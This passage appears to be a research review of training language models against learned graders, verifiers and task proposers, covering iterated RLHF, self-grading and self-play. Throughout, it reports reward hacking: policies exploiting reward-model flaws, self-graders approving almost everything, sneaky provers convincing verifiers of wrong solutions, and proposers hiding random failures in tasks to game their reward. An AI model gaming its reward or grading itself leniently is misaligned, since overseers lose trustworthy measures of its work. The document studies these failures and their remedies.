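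Chen and colleagues come closest to testing whether cycles in human data would destabilise training. They used human ratings to build preference tables for sets of four answers, then ran penalised updates on 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. On average, updates on the cyclic tables oscillated more when the penalty was weaker or the reference followed the latest model more closely. But Chen and colleagues picked a quality such as helpfulness at random for each pair of answers, which itself creates cycles, and did not train a language model.

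In the tables with a consistent ranking, the same settings instead pushed nearly all the probability onto one answer. So the rarity of preferences without a consistent ranking is a good reason to doubt that preference training often circles, but it doesn't make it safe to use a reference that follows the model.

### Whose preferences?

At best, all these algorithms converge to the equilibrium of the judge's preferences. If a judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time regardless of content, the equilibrium without a penalty is to give the longest answer available, and no rival policy can win more than half of its comparisons against that one. Retraining the judge might correct the fault, but it would also change the game, which the next section covers.

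Human judges have faults too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators' choices reflect no settled opinion, or depend on how the question is worded. Xing adds that an even split between two answers may mean that people missed an important difference, not that the answers are equally good.

A judge's errors can also destabilise training directly. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that self-play degenerates when the judge confidently prefers one of two answers that mean the same thing, because the model then fits the judge's noise. Its remedy includes adjusting the judge's verdicts on pairs with nearly the same meaning.

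## What happens when a model and its grader are retrained on each other?

A grader is most reliable on answers like those in its training data. A policy trained to score highly drifts away from those answers, and the grader scores some of the new ones too high. The score then keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. The usual fix is to collect new judgements on the policy's latest answers, retrain the grader on them, and train the policy again. But retraining the grader changes the reward for answers the policy already gives, so the policy and the grader are now each learning in response to the other.

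The loop can go wrong even if every new judgement is correct. As an invented example, let x be how far the policy pushes some trait, such as length, beyond the original model at x = 0. True quality is x − x²/2, which peaks at x = 1 and is back at its starting level by x = 2. The grader can only fit a straight line, so comparisons between answers near x teach it the local slope, 1 − x. The policy then restarts from 0 and maximises the grader's score minus a penalty of τx²/2, which takes it to

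x′ = (1 − x)/τ

If the grader trains on comparisons from every round so far, it learns the average of the slopes instead. With τ = 0.5, the two methods give very different results.

| Grader's training data | Policy's position, round by round | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 0, 2, −2, 6, −10 | Growing swings |
| All rounds so far | 0, 2, 0, 0.67, 0.67 | Settles |

The first move is ordinary overoptimisation, in which the grader's score rises by 2 but the policy overshoots the peak, leaving quality no higher than before. A grader trained only on the latest answers then overcorrects, while the pooled grader settles at 2/3, the best position when the penalty is included. With τ above 1, both methods settle.

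Unlike the forecast of the biased coin, a grader doesn't change the truth it predicts. The policy's drift changes which answers appear but not which of two answers is better. A grader that matched true quality everywhere would therefore fit any data the policy produced, and retraining would leave it unchanged. The swings in the example occur because the grader is too simple to match true quality everywhere.

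### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this loop on language models. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the grader is a reward model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In this experiment, a fixed model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the people, so Wolf and colleagues could measure the "true" reward throughout. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million.

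In each of four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the large model chose between them. A new reward model trained on the choices, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. The results cover eight random seeds, except for one configuration that had four.

In the first round, the policy's true reward collapsed to below zero once its KL divergence from the original model passed about 200 nats (the natural-logarithm unit). The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so the penalty for a drift of 200 nats was only 0.02. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original model kept a positive true reward even at that distance. But most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

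Average scores understate the remaining difference between the reward model's scores and the large model's. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores, which moved apart again in every round when the policy drifted far from the original.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, as in the example, but probably for a different reason. By the fourth round the pool held four times as much data as a single round. A fixed-size sample drawn from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest data alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from more data, not from mixing old and new. At 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of past reward models did not match pooling. At 160 million, averaging their scores came close by the fourth round, as did using the lowest score any of them gave.

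Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most robust choice, though it discards whatever the policy has learned. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their answers had lost variety, so training had little to select from. The KL penalty also measured drift from each round's starting point, so it no longer pulled the policy back towards the original model.

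A compromise was to start each round partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. Results improved steadily on average, but the most overoptimised seeds did not recover. The method did better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might eventually match restarting.

These results come from small models and a judge that never changed. Real human preferences would give the reward model a noisier target.

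### Performative prediction without the guarantee

Wolf and colleagues point out that this loop is a case of performative prediction, and more specifically of strategic classification. The reward model is the learner, and the policy is the world that responds to it. Each reward model shapes its own data, which are the answers of a policy trained to score well on it. A reward model is performatively stable if it is still the best fit to those answers.

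Wolf and colleagues describe such a reward model as no longer overoptimised. That description seems too strong for a small model, because even its best fit may overrate some answers.

Wolf and colleagues note that the contraction theorem does not guarantee convergence here, because a slight change in the reward model can greatly change the policy trained against it. The loop may still settle. The flattening after three rounds is consistent with that, but four rounds are too few to rule out a slow cycle.

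### A verifier that trains alongside the solver

Retraining can also be much more frequent. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a solver for maths problems alongside a verifier, a separate model that marks every step of a solution and then gives an overall verdict. The solver updates three times for each verifier update. Both models have about 7 billion parameters. The verifier receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the answer key, plus a bonus for correct formatting. The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and the verifier's marks for each step add to or subtract from its reward.

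Only the solver has a moving reward target here. The correct verdict on a given solution depends on the answer key, so it stays the same as the solver changes. The solver's reward for that solution can change because the step marks can change. To limit this, the recipe reduces the weight on the step marks from 0.1 to 0.001 during training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, so the solver ends up learning almost entirely from the answer key.

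Even with an answer key, the verifier can collapse. Most solutions are wrong early in training, and the verifier quickly learned to call everything incorrect. The remedy weights correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their counts, so the rarer kind gets more weight. If 10% of solutions are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as an incorrect one, and correct solutions supply about 25% of the training signal.

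After 200 updates, the solver averaged 46.1% accuracy on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for training on the answer key alone. The solver matched the final score of ordinary training after 60 updates, but this count doesn't include the compute used to run and train the verifier.

A smaller experiment, using two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, froze each model in turn while training the other. The task was to join the last letters of a list of words, so a program could check every step. With the solver frozen, the verifier improved at first and then stalled. With the verifier frozen, the solver made no progress for 20 steps and finished below a solver trained without any verifier. This shows that a poor verifier does harm if it isn't retrained, but not that retraining a verifier alongside the solver works better than using a good fixed one.

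### When the model grades itself

A developer can save memory by using one network as both policy and grader, but then an update to the policy also changes the grader. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this setup with a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to follow instructions. Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The model in training wrote an answer, graded it against the checklist, and received a higher reward the more items it judged satisfied.

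Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse because the model comes to approve almost everything. The agents that Xue and colleagues trained without a separate scoring step failed in the same way.

The derivative of the average reward shows where the inflation comes from. If π(y) is the probability of an answer y, r(y) is the model's own mark for it, and both depend on the same weights θ, the slope of the average reward is

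Σ r(y) × ∂π(y)/∂θ + Σ π(y) × ∂r(y)/∂θ

A model's average reward can rise because it gives well-marked answers more often, or because the answers it already gives get higher marks. With a separate, fixed grader, only the first can happen. When the model and grader share weights, even an update calculated only to make well-marked answers more frequent also changes the marks, and nothing in the reward opposes that change if the marks go up.

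A model that grades its own answers can also raise its reward more by grading leniently than by answering better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of its answers are good, and that it approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Its average reward is 0.66. Raising the share of good answers to 70% increases the reward to 0.72. Keeping the share at 60% but approving 95% of good answers and 60% of bad ones increases it to 0.81.

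Dash and colleagues combined four remedies. They also trained the model as a grader on examples with known labels, which gave it a standard independent of its own judgments. They replayed its recent answers as further grading examples, labelled by the model's repeated votes when these were clear enough. They penalized "yes" votes on answers that had failed the checklist as a whole, and they had the model vote several times on each item to reduce noise.

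| Version, after 100 steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Replayed answers added, 3 votes | 76.27% |
| Replayed answers added, 8 votes | 77.02% |

The order is plausible, but the differences between scores are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so if the model answers each one once, each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Dash and colleagues measured the collapse over 400 steps but the remedies over only 100, so these figures do not show that the remedies would hold up in a longer run.

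The score was much higher with a separate grader, reaching 84.20% after 500 steps when a fixed 20-billion-parameter model marked the checklists. When the grader was a frozen copy of the starting model, the score was 73.83% after 200 steps, no better than before training. A fixed grader therefore prevents always-yes collapse, but it must also be good enough for the policy to learn from.

### Making answers easy to judge

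A self-grading model can inflate its reward in other ways than approving everything. In *V1* (2026), Singh, Li and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to judge pairs of its own programs. Hidden tests supplied the ground truth for both tasks. The judge scores each program, and the trainer rescales the score to between 0 and 1. The judge earns up to half a point per program, depending on how close that score is to the test result.

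One reported risk is an "empty solution loop". If the judge trains on pairs of failed programs, the model may start to write empty or obviously broken ones because the judge can easily recognise them as wrong. Suppose real attempts at a hard problem pass the tests 10% of the time, and the judge receives an average reward of 0.6. If both rewards count equally, the total is 0.7. Empty programs never pass, but the judge can get the maximum reward by scoring them all at zero, which raises the total to 1.0.

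An ordinary policy-gradient update credits the judge's reward only to the text of the verdict, so a program gets no direct credit for being easy to judge. Any drift towards empty programs would have to come through the shared weights. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program, so a model that writes nothing useful gets no reward for judging.

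They also describe a "safe bet collapse", in which the judge gives every program a score near 0.5 so it is never badly wrong. Their remedy is to give the judge no reward for a score more than 0.2 from the true value.

With both safeguards, the model's first-attempt success rate on three coding benchmarks was 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs. Singh and colleagues also trained a version whose judging examples all came from the starting model. This version did worse on every benchmark when it had to choose among 16 of its own programs. This is some direct evidence that a grader benefits from being updated as the policy changes, at least when test results keep correcting it.

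### Treating newer answers as better

Labels for retraining the grader are often expensive or unavailable. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids new labels by assuming that the policy improves with training. The policy first trains on the reward model's preferences. The reward model then trains to prefer the updated policy's answers over the earlier policy's. If the policy earned higher reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, this second step reinforces the flaw.

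Several safeguards reduce the risk. Shi and colleagues keep the checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy, drop pairs in which the older answer scores much higher, and stop if the win rate falls below 60%. They also restart the reward model from its original weights each time and train it on a mixture of newer-against-older pairs and comparisons labelled by the original reward model. Using only the original model's labels instead of the mixture lowered the policy's scores on two chat benchmarks by 6.3 and 3.5 points. Using only newer-against-older pairs harmed the policy less but slightly weakened the reward model.

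The method worked well over a short run. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated training against a fixed reward model. The retrained reward model also worked better for a different policy, raising the result of a single round of training from 42.0% to 46.8%. This suggests that the reward model had really improved, since the second policy played no part in the retraining.

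A longer run showed that the safeguards were weak. Shi and colleagues split the data into four smaller rounds and compared the reward model's evaluations with those from GPT-4, the evaluator used in AlpacaEval.

| Round | Win rate over previous policy, by the reward model | AlpacaEval win rate, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

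In the fourth round, the reward model still preferred the new policy to the old one, although the outside judge's score had dropped by 4.6 points. The 60% threshold caught the decline, but a 55% threshold would have missed it. The internal win rate alone cannot show which threshold is right.

Shi and colleagues also prove that each round improves the reward model's average score on ideal answers. The proof assumes exact optimisation and unbiased labels, and the main doubt is whether the labels are unbiased. The average score is also a weak measure of progress, because a reward model could raise it by adding one point to every score without changing any preference.

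### Prover–verifier games

An older approach makes wrong answers harder to spot, so that the grader has to improve. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model from the GPT-4 family to solve school maths problems in two roles. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that did so. In each round, the verifier trained on labelled solutions from a balanced mix of earlier provers, and the provers then trained against the new verifier.

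The sneaky role reverses the incentive behind the empty solution loop, since a wrong solution now earns more if it is hard to recognise as wrong. Using earlier provers also resembles pooling in iterated RLHF, since it makes the verifier less likely to forget old tricks.

Kirchner and colleagues describe the goal as a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. They prove that, if provers could give any solution, such an equilibrium exists exactly when two conditions can hold together: the helpful prover always gives correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. However, the training procedure does not make the verifier a leader in the sense of the earlier sections, because the verifier learns from past solutions and does not account for how the provers will respond to its next update. Kirchner and colleagues therefore claim only that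 training can find an approximate local equilibrium.

Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge under a time limit, while the sneaky prover's errors became harder for them to catch. The helpful prover remained less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a gap the paper calls a legibility tax.

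Later systems have mostly dropped the sneaky role. The verifier in *RL Tango* learns from the solver's honest mistakes, and the one in *V1* shares the solver's weights. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (Yu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to fill in tax forms and a verifier to decide whether to challenge each entry. A challenge must include a claim, an argument and evidence, and the generator then keeps or revises the entry.

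The verifier earns 1 for challenging a wrong entry or accepting a correct one. After a challenge, the generator earns 1 if the entry it submits is correct. Neither reward depends on whether the other model was persuaded, so each model's best decision for a given entry and proposed revision stays the same throughout training. As one model learns, it changes only which entries, challenges and revisions the other encounters.

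Yu and colleagues report that, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, training the generator and grader on each other gives higher accuracy than training the generator alone. Their convergence analysis shows that if training settles at an isolated, stable point, that point is a candidate for a local equilibrium, but it does not show that training will settle.

### What keeps the grader tied to the truth

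These designs differ most in whether the models in the loop can influence the evidence that corrects the grader.

| Design | What corrects the grader | Can the trained models influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | New choices by a fixed, larger judge | Only by finding answers the judge overrates |
| *RL Tango* | Answer key | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Program tests | Only by finding gaps in the tests |
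| Kirchner and colleagues | Answer key, with deliberately misleading solutions | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Correctness labels | No |
| Dash and colleagues | Labelled examples and the model's own votes | Yes, through the votes |
| Shi and colleagues | The assumption that newer answers are better | Yes |

Training can still collapse with a grounded reward, as it did when the verifier called everything incorrect. But the grounded reward makes the collapse visible, because the verifier is marked wrong each time it rejects a correct solution. If the labels come from the grader's own judgments instead, training can collapse while the scores still look good.

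The anchor may also cover only part of what the grader does. An answer key can correct the overall verdict on a solution but not the mark for each step. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, the verifier from *RL Tango* averaged 43.9 out of 100. That beats most graders of its size, but many step marks are still wrong, which is a good reason to reduce their weight as training goes on.

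The best-anchored designs also work on tasks where a program or an answer key could supply the reward without a learned grader. On those tasks, the grader mainly adds detail and speeds up learning. Developers need learned graders most for open-ended writing and advice, where no answer key exists. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains a policy for such tasks together with a model that writes the marking criteria. Training switches to the criteria-writing model when the policy's answers keep getting nearly the same reward, and back to the policy when the criteria stop improving.

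This timing makes sense, because a policy learns little when all its answers score alike. But uniformly high scores can mean either that the answers are good or that the policy has learned to exploit the criteria. Telling these apart requires judgements from outside the loop, such as a small set of human comparisons that neither model trains on.

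## What happens when one model sets the tasks that another must solve?

In proposer–solver training, one model (the proposer) writes problems and another (the solver) learns by attempting them. This lets training continue after human-written problems run out. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one network for both roles. As proposer, the network writes a short Python program and an input. A computer runs the program and records the output, discarding programs that fail. As solver, the network is given some of these three items (program, input and output) and has to work out what is missing. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Training on these problems alone raised the scores of code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

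### A reward that falls as the solver learns

The proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise it earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each task and each one succeeds with probability p. All eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the proposer then gets 0 instead of 1, so its average reward is

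(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

Now suppose that one round of training improves the solver on two tasks:

| Task | Solver's success rate, before and after | Proposer's reward before | Proposer's reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25%, then 75% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| B | 5%, then 25% | 0.29 | 0.65 |

The tasks are the same in both columns, but the proposer should now write task B instead of task A. The reward target moves by design, to push the proposer towards harder tasks as the solver improves.

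The average reward is highest when p is about 26%. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* uses a version of this reward that penalizes tasks that are too easy or too hard. Its average reward is the same curve stretched and shifted vertically, so it peaks at the same p.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two separate models, a proposer that writes questions and a solver that answers them, without a program to check the answers. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. According to *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), the proposer earns the most reward when half of the solver's answers match the most common one.

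Feedback in these systems is self-defeating because setting a task trains the solver on it, which lowers the reward for setting it again. In the earlier examples, systems with this kind of feedback settled if the steps were small enough. Here the feedback could also produce a cycle, because if the solver forgets old tasks while it learns new ones, setting the old tasks becomes rewarding again.

Many systems slow the target down by training the proposer and solver in turn. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer trains against the solver's latest checkpoint, which stays fixed until the solver's phase begins, so the proposer's target moves only between phases. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that also learns, so the problems in the previous section also apply. Attackers set tasks too, but their reward is highest when the defender always fails.

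### Filtering the tasks

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether stability depends more on the rewards or on which tasks enter training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to both set and solve tasks. Its main task was to predict what a Python program prints.

Their filter admits a task only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, training admits every response the software can parse. The solver's reward is either grounded, meaning it depends on the program's actual output, or equal to the share of the solver's 16 answers that agree with the one being scored. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the actual output or the proposer's own claim of what it is.

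Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations on Python and on a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid program returns a single whole number.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
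| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, all runs with the filter improved greatly, while those without it fell to almost zero. With the filter on, replacing the grounded solver reward with an agreement reward lowered performance by only 4 points.

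The second task helps separate two causes of collapse. Without the filter, solvers with a grounded reward collapsed on Python but stayed near their starting accuracy on the small language. The output of a Python program can depend on random ordering, rounding or side effects, so the "correct" answer may be arbitrary. The small language rules this out, so the collapse on Python comes from bad data.

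Solvers rewarded for agreement fell below their starting accuracy on both tasks. On the Python task, all 16 answers agreed within about 200 steps, but almost none were correct. The reward was then at its maximum, so nothing pushed the solver back towards correct answers. The agents of Xue and colleagues that approved every solution had reached the same kind of equilibrium.

The small-language results are less certain than the Python ones. The test used 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The gains of 7 to 10 points with the filter are therefore only moderately strong evidence.

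Pu and colleagues conclude that the data matter more than the reward. But their filter runs each program, so it is a grounded check too. The experiment shows that one grounded check on the tasks can make up for an ungrounded reward, but not that a loop can do without outside evidence.

### A better-informed proposer can make things worse

Pu and colleagues also report that when the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster with a grounded proposer than with one rewarded on its own claims. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and explain that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge sooner.

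The evidence for the paradox is thin because it comes from comparing two runs that both ended near zero. On the small language, the grounded proposer's run finished at 0.38 and the other at 0.18, so better information may have helped there. Pu and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which counts against the paradox. A safer conclusion is that grounding the proposer does not protect a solver whose own reward is ungrounded.

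### How much leakage the filter can tolerate

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the filter has to be by letting through a fraction of the tasks that failed the check. They ran this test on the version in which neither reward is grounded.

Letting through 5% of failed tasks raised the gap between agreement and accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but only 0.004 at 40%. A developer who watched only a broader average over several kinds of problem would have noticed this collapse much too late, because that average was still slightly above its starting value at 40% and fell below it only at 70%.

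Leakage can also do harm when it starts late. One run used the strict filter for 150 steps, then let through 5% of failed tasks. It reached 0.481 by step 500, compared with 0.686 for a run that kept the strict filter. Oddly, the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. Results may vary a lot between runs, in which case the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

The strict filter did not keep training from stalling. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the task pool. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems arrived, then more slowly from old ones until about step 440, when it stalled. Loosening the filter did not help, because most rejected proposals were the wrong difficulty for the solver.

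### The right difficulty can still be the wrong task

A task can be solvable, checkable and suitably hard but still teach nothing useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of what each task would teach. It compares the direction of the update that solving the task would cause with that of the update from a set of reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

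In the coding setup from *Absolute Zero*, with 32 maths problems as the reference, this reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on maths. The maths gain is about as large as the spread across the three runs, so it is less certain than the coding gain.

The new reward introduced its own shortcut in a second experiment, on theorem proving. The proposer saw the theorem that supplied the reference update, and up to 96% of its eligible proposals were near-copies of that theorem, compared with under 1% for the difficulty reward. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced copying to below 0.5%. The system then matched the difficulty reward's final coverage with 40% less computing time, though this result comes from one run of each method.

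In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem over longer runs. They aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The proposer wrote an easier problem related to each unsolved theorem, and a frozen model called the Guide scored each problem for relevance and clarity.

In another experiment, the proposer neither saw the unsolved theorems nor received scores from the Guide. It produced many hard but solvable problems, yet training on them was no better than training on the theorems alone.

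### Can a proposer win without teaching anything?

*Self-Play SWE-RL* trains one model both to insert bugs into real software, as the proposer, and to repair them, as the solver. Its appendix describes the strategies mentioned in the first section, which a capable enough proposer could use to earn the maximum reward whatever the solver does.

The simplest trick is a test that passes at random 26% of the time. No repair can improve those odds. Running the test twice and requiring the same result helps little, because two runs agree 62% of the time. Ten runs all agree only about 5% of the time, but the proposer can get around any number of repetitions by deriving the random number from the text of the solver's code. Repeated runs of the same code then always agree, even though the result still varies between attempts. If the proposer can't control the tests, it can hide a random failure in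 the program and scramble the code until the solver can't find it.

A similar trick would work for tasks that ask the solver to predict a program's output. Suppose the proposer writes a long calculation that ends by taking the remainder after division by 4. The output is the same on every run, so the task passes the filter that Pu and colleagues used. A solver that cannot follow the calculation has to guess and is right about 25% of the time, which gives the proposer almost its maximum reward.

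This argument assumes, among other things, that the solver's attempts differ. If they didn't, a test based on the text of its code would pass or fail them all, and the proposer would be penalized for setting a task at the wrong difficulty. The paper also notes in a footnote that the hidden-failure strategy is not strictly dominant, because the solver could lower its success rate further, though it has no reason to.

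The proposer also has to discover the trick. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model sometimes tries, and the paper notes that even a very capable proposer might miss the trick if it does not know how its training works. At first, the reward does not favour the trick, because an ordinary bug that the solver fixes 26% of the time earns just as much. The trick gains an advantage only when suitable ordinary bugs become hard to find, which suggests that the danger grows with the length of the run.

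Noise also protects the solver. If a task's true success rate is 26%, the rate measured over eight attempts has a standard error of about 15 points, so the proposer gets only a rough signal about which tasks are best.

The paper's second argument depends on much weaker assumptions. A "tunnel-vision" proposer finds one kind of task that it can make harder without limit, such as multiplying longer numbers, and sets nothing else. It can also chain tasks together. If the solver gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a chain of six 26% of the time. When the solver improves to 90% per step, the proposer can restore nearly the same difficulty with a chain of 13. The solver still learns, but only about one narrow kind of task. *Explorer-Zero* treats longer sequences of subtasks as a sign of progress, and they may well be if the steps stay varied.

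Bailey and colleagues observed this kind of drift when they removed the Guide. Over 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The harm was modest, since a curve fitted to the results suggests that training would eventually prove 65.5% of theorems without the Guide and 67.1% with it. Differences below 1.1 points could come from the fitting.

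The bug-repair system did not collapse in this way during its 150 training steps, and its scores on two benchmarks of real software problems rose by 10.4 and 7.8 points. A proposer given only a simple instruction to insert bugs made trivial one-line changes, which is nearly the opposite of the predicted failure. The paper recommends basing tasks on varied real code, keeping the proposer close to its starting behaviour and limiting how long self-play runs. A KL penalty towards the original model would help keep the proposer close to that behaviour.

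### When the solver stops varying its answers

Difficulty rewards work only if the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. Suppose one solver has a 50% chance of solving each task, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so both have an accuracy of 50%. With eight attempts per task, the proposer receives an average reward of about 0.50 from the first solver and nothing from the second.

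Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a common type of reinforcement learning algorithm. The solver's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, fell quickly. Success rates then bunched at 0 and 1, and the proposer received too little reward to learn from. The system proved about as many theorems as CISPO did without a proposer. A different algorithm, which trained the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time, kept entropy stable, and the proposer then learned. Bailey and colleagues suggest that an entropy bonus or a KL penalty might also fix the problem with CISPO.

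Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found that entropy also fell in the *Absolute Zero* system at both model sizes they tested. In the smaller model, it fell less when they stopped training the proposer role, likely because training one network in two roles applies twice as many updates.

Lost variety may also limit what the solver can eventually do. Chae and colleagues found that the trained models beat the original ones when allowed a few attempts per problem. The original models led when allowed many attempts, but that lead was not statistically significant. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already find.

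They also prove that this kind of training cannot produce an answer to which the original model gives zero probability. The theorem excludes very little, since a language model gives almost every text some probability. A stronger claim is that, in practice, training also cannot produce answers that the original model is very unlikely to give. The results of Bailey and colleagues offer encouraging evidence against this claim. Their full system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning without a proposer never proved, although it also generated about twice as many attempts.

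### When the questions stop varying

A proposer can keep its questions at the right difficulty while largely repeating them. *R-Zero* penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch, but it compares only their wording and does not check earlier rounds. Li and colleagues found that the penalty shrank during training while repetition grew. The share of questions that matched one from an earlier round, as classified by GPT-4o, rose from 71% to 84%.

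The performance gains did not last either. On a 4-billion-parameter model, *R-Zero* raised the average maths score from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, but the score fell back to 42.9 after the fifth. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell less, from a peak of about 55 to 53.1.

*R-Diverse* stores earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. It translates each question into a short program before comparing it with others, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as a repeat of one about cars and wheels. It also mixes some old questions into the solver's training. The smaller model's score rose in each of the five rounds and reached 52.6, while the larger model's reached 56.5. Removing the memory, and with it the old questions in the solver's training, lowered the smaller model's final score by 3.0 points. Comparing the questions' original wording instead of programs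 lowered it by 2.1.

Both methods train the solver on its own most common answers, so errors in those labels cannot fully explain why *R-Zero* declined. The errors may still have contributed, because repeating a question also repeats any error in its label.

### Is the moving target to blame?

If the moving reward target were the main cause of these failures, freezing the proposer should help. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned arithmetic, algebra and coding from its own questions, and varies how often the proposer role trained, including never. Several other teams made a similar comparison.

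| Experiment | What stayed fixed | Compared with training both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | The proposer | Fewer theorems proved |
| *Self-Play SWE-RL* | A set of bugs from earlier runs | Fewer problems solved |
| Chen and colleagues | Training of the proposer role only | 1.4, 3.7 and 4.8 points lower |
| *CompassPlay* | Training of the proposer role only | 1.9 points lower on coding, 0.3 higher on maths |

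None of these results suggests that freezing the proposer improves training much. Bailey and colleagues give the clearest reason. Their solver soon mastered the problems a fixed proposer could write and then ran out of useful ones. The last two rows are weaker tests of freezing because both roles share one network, so training the solver still changes the proposer.

*Self-Play SWE-RL* also removed the solver's success rate from the proposer's reward, leaving only a check that each bug was valid. The reward for a given bug then no longer depended on the solver, though the proposer still changed because it shared weights with the solver. The results were almost as good, so rewarding the proposer for bugs of the right difficulty seems to have made little difference in that system.

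Some evidence suggests that a target can move too fast. When Chen and colleagues trained the proposer at every step, algebra accuracy averaged 55.6% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Training it every fifth step gave an average of 60.0% and a standard deviation of 1.0 points. The coding results showed the same pattern. Three runs are too few to measure spread well, but the direction of the difference matches the theory of two learners.

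A better test for cycling gives each saved solver the questions from every round, as in the checkpoint tables in the first section. Li and colleagues did this for the smaller *R-Diverse* model, using 200 questions per round and answers from GPT-4o.

| Questions from | Original model | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 3 | Solver after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5% | 55.0% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
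| Round 3 | 46.5% | 47.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Round 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.5% |

Later solvers do better on every set in the table, and later questions are harder for every solver. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but the overall pattern is steady progress, with no sign that the solver forgot old material.

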